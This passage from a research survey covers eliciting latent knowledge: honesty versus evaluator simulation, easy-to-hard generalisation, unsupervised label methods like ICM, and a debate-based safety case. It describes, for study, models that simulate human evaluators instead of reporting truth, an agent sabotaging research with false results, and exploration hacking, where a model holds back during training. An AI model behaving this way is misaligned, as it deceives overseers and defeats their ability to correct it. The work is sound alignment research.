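*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each fact, decision and reward, and arrows showing what influences what. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model can make a good guess about it. But the developers don't observe sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, and training cannot directly reward a correct answer about it.

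An answer is honest if it reports what the model itself considers most likely. For a question about $Y$, given the model's observations $o$, the answer $y$ is honest if

$$P_{\text{model}}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ P_{\text{model}}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible } \hat y$$

An honest answer can be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will honestly repeat their rare mistakes. A referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes will honestly overrule correct calls. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide if the model's observations settle the question and its picture of the world is accurate enough to make use of them. When both conditions hold, rewarding the model for true answers also rewards it for honest ones.

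Whether a model's honesty carries over to new questions depends on the judge. Friedl and colleagues call the judge the "evaluator" and the human simulator an "evaluation simulator".

| Evaluator's mistakes | Result for a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Predictable mistakes during training | It becomes an evaluation simulator |
| None during training, but some on other questions | It may be honest or an evaluation simulator |
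| Only random mistakes | Honest answers can still earn the most reward |

The first row makes systematic human error more serious. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and always misjudge one type that makes up 1% of them. An honest model disagrees with those 100 labels, while a model that predicts people's judgments can match all 10,000. If the 100 errors were random instead, neither model could predict which labels were wrong, and both would disagree with about 100.

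The second row is the impossibility result that gives the paper its title. It assumes that training does not favour any one of the models that do equally well on the training questions. Real training procedures do favour some models, such as those close to what a pretrained model already does. This bias could lead to honesty or to simulation, and the theorem does not show which is more likely. The title is therefore stronger than the result, which is that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. Such feedback might still produce honest models most of the time.

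The theorems also describe models that respond optimally to every change in their circumstances, which no real model does. And they assume that people and the model share concepts, so they don't cover ontology mismatch.

### Learning from easy questions

Researchers study easy-to-hard generalisation by training a model on easy questions and testing it on hard ones whose answers they know. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results. The most encouraging came from Hase and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

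Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, using existing answers from more than 4,000 language models per benchmark, and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they were trained on. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when it was large, some models did worse than before training.

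The training method may explain part of this. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler versions of multi-step tasks. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the harder versions, and reinforcement learning helped most. The gains were close to zero or negative when the same procedures appeared in a different form.

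In the 2025 study *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, a model trained on the easiest of five difficulty levels solved 97.5% of problems at that level and 32.5% at the hardest. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the problems are harder, but models trained on the two hardest levels did better than it did at every level.

These experiments provide little evidence about the vault, because they mainly test whether training on easy questions makes a model able to solve harder ones. In the vault, the predictor already has the information, and it is uncertain whether the reporter will report it. "Hard" also means something different for supervision, where the hard questions are those that people cannot judge. Some of these may be easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty were a poor guide to what language models find hard. The experiments also use questions whose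 answers people know, so a model that had learned to predict what experts believe would pass them too.

### Training on the model's own consistent answers

If human labels can teach a model to imitate human judgment, developers could try leaving them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with Internal Coherence Maximisation (ICM), which fine-tunes a model on labels that the model itself has produced. (Jiaxin Wen, the first author, also led the story experiment in the first section.)

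ICM starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. It searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})-I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label, "true" or "false". The sum is high if the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea, such as mathematical correctness. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true". Without this term, the search can give every claim the same label. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$.

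The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step the program picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
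|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The blog post task comes closest to a question people cannot judge, since human annotators were right about only 60% of the posts. The model did far better without human labels.

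Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant from a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with it, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train the assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure how well the assistant met the company's existing standard, not whether it was honest about things people can't check.

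ICM can find only ideas that already stand out to the pretrained model. The researchers showed this by secretly preferring poems that contain the word "sun". When asked which poem was better, the model picked the one with "sun" no more often than chance.

The bigger problem for ELK is that "what people believe" is also a consistent idea. Suppose there are 100 claims, and the model gives each label a probability of 90% when the labels follow the truth. The sum in the formula is then $100\ln 0.9\approx-10.5$. If labels that follow human opinion raise the probability to 92%, the sum rises to about −8.3, and ICM selects those labels instead. The check for contradictions doesn't help, because mistaken beliefs about separate questions don't have to contradict each other.

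The result on misconceptions is some evidence against this worry, since the model mostly chose the truth over popular errors. But people have already corrected those errors in writing, and the model probably learned from those corrections. More generally, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a 2026 theoretical paper covering both debate and ICM, proves that such methods succeed if the model's initial expectations closely match the process that produced the data. Developers could not directly check this match on questions beyond human knowledge.

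### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used various prompts, as well as probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained one probe to recognise truth using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They trained others without labels, to find patterns that separate a claim from its opposite.

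In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two mathematics solutions. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods, compared with less than five when they added extra punctuation instead. The character's opinion apparently stood out more in the model than the punctuation did and drew the methods away from the truth, which is the same kind of error the human simulator makes.

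Political statements caused a similar failure. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all methods gave labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy.

In another test, the methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. This is some evidence for easy-to-hard generalisation, though the result depended heavily on the model.

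The methods also produced about the same confidence scores for political value judgments as for mathematics, so the scores would not have helped anyone identify questions with no factual answer. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training, or pooling many probes, helped only in some cases.

Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so they did not test ICM in its full form, but they did test a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. They mainly warn that such failures can go unnoticed. They could measure these failures because they had the correct answers, which developers lack on the questions where they would most want to use these methods.

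### What a safety case for debate needs

Developers could rely less on generalisation by continuing to train a model while it is in use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues build on this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. To argue that the agent is safe, the company would have to establish four claims:

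1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The theory of debate mainly supports the second claim. Even for that claim, Buhl and colleagues note that turning knowledge learned from many examples into arguments could require enormous argument trees. This problem is similar to the ELK report's counterexample about how much work explanation can take.

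The first claim fails if the agent holds back during training. A debater might avoid a good counterargument so that training never reinforces it. Rewards would level off, and developers could wrongly conclude that the debaters had found their best strategies. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Ruling it out takes evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they did not know how to get reliable evidence of this kind.

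For the third claim, a debate would judge every answer and action during use, and developers would regularly retrain the agent on the results. The agent would then face the same incentives as in training, but people's systematic errors would keep affecting the reward. If the agent can learn to predict those errors, the theorem by Friedl and colleagues implies that further training pushes it towards simulating the evaluator.

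The fourth claim restricts where the company can use the agent. Let $\rho$ be the most that one bad decision can cost and $k$ the number of decisions between updates. The product $\rho k$ has to be small compared with what is at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned system, is then at most on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

The upper limit on the average loss per decision falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions, so after 10,000 decisions it is a tenth of what it was after 100.

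In the proposed setting, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one to two weeks of human work. It then hands over a research paper, which has to pass several debates, and the developers reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible and that the errors may be part of one plan. If the agent takes 20,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, the company has to show that no 20 actions could together cause a disaster.

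An agent that controls a power grid would not meet this condition, because one bad action could do great damage before developers could retrain it. For such uses, developers would need evidence that the agent will behave well the first time it meets a new situation, including one where it could get away with behaving badly. Buhl and colleagues offered only early ideas for getting this evidence, and did not think their sketch could yet support a strong argument even for the research agent.
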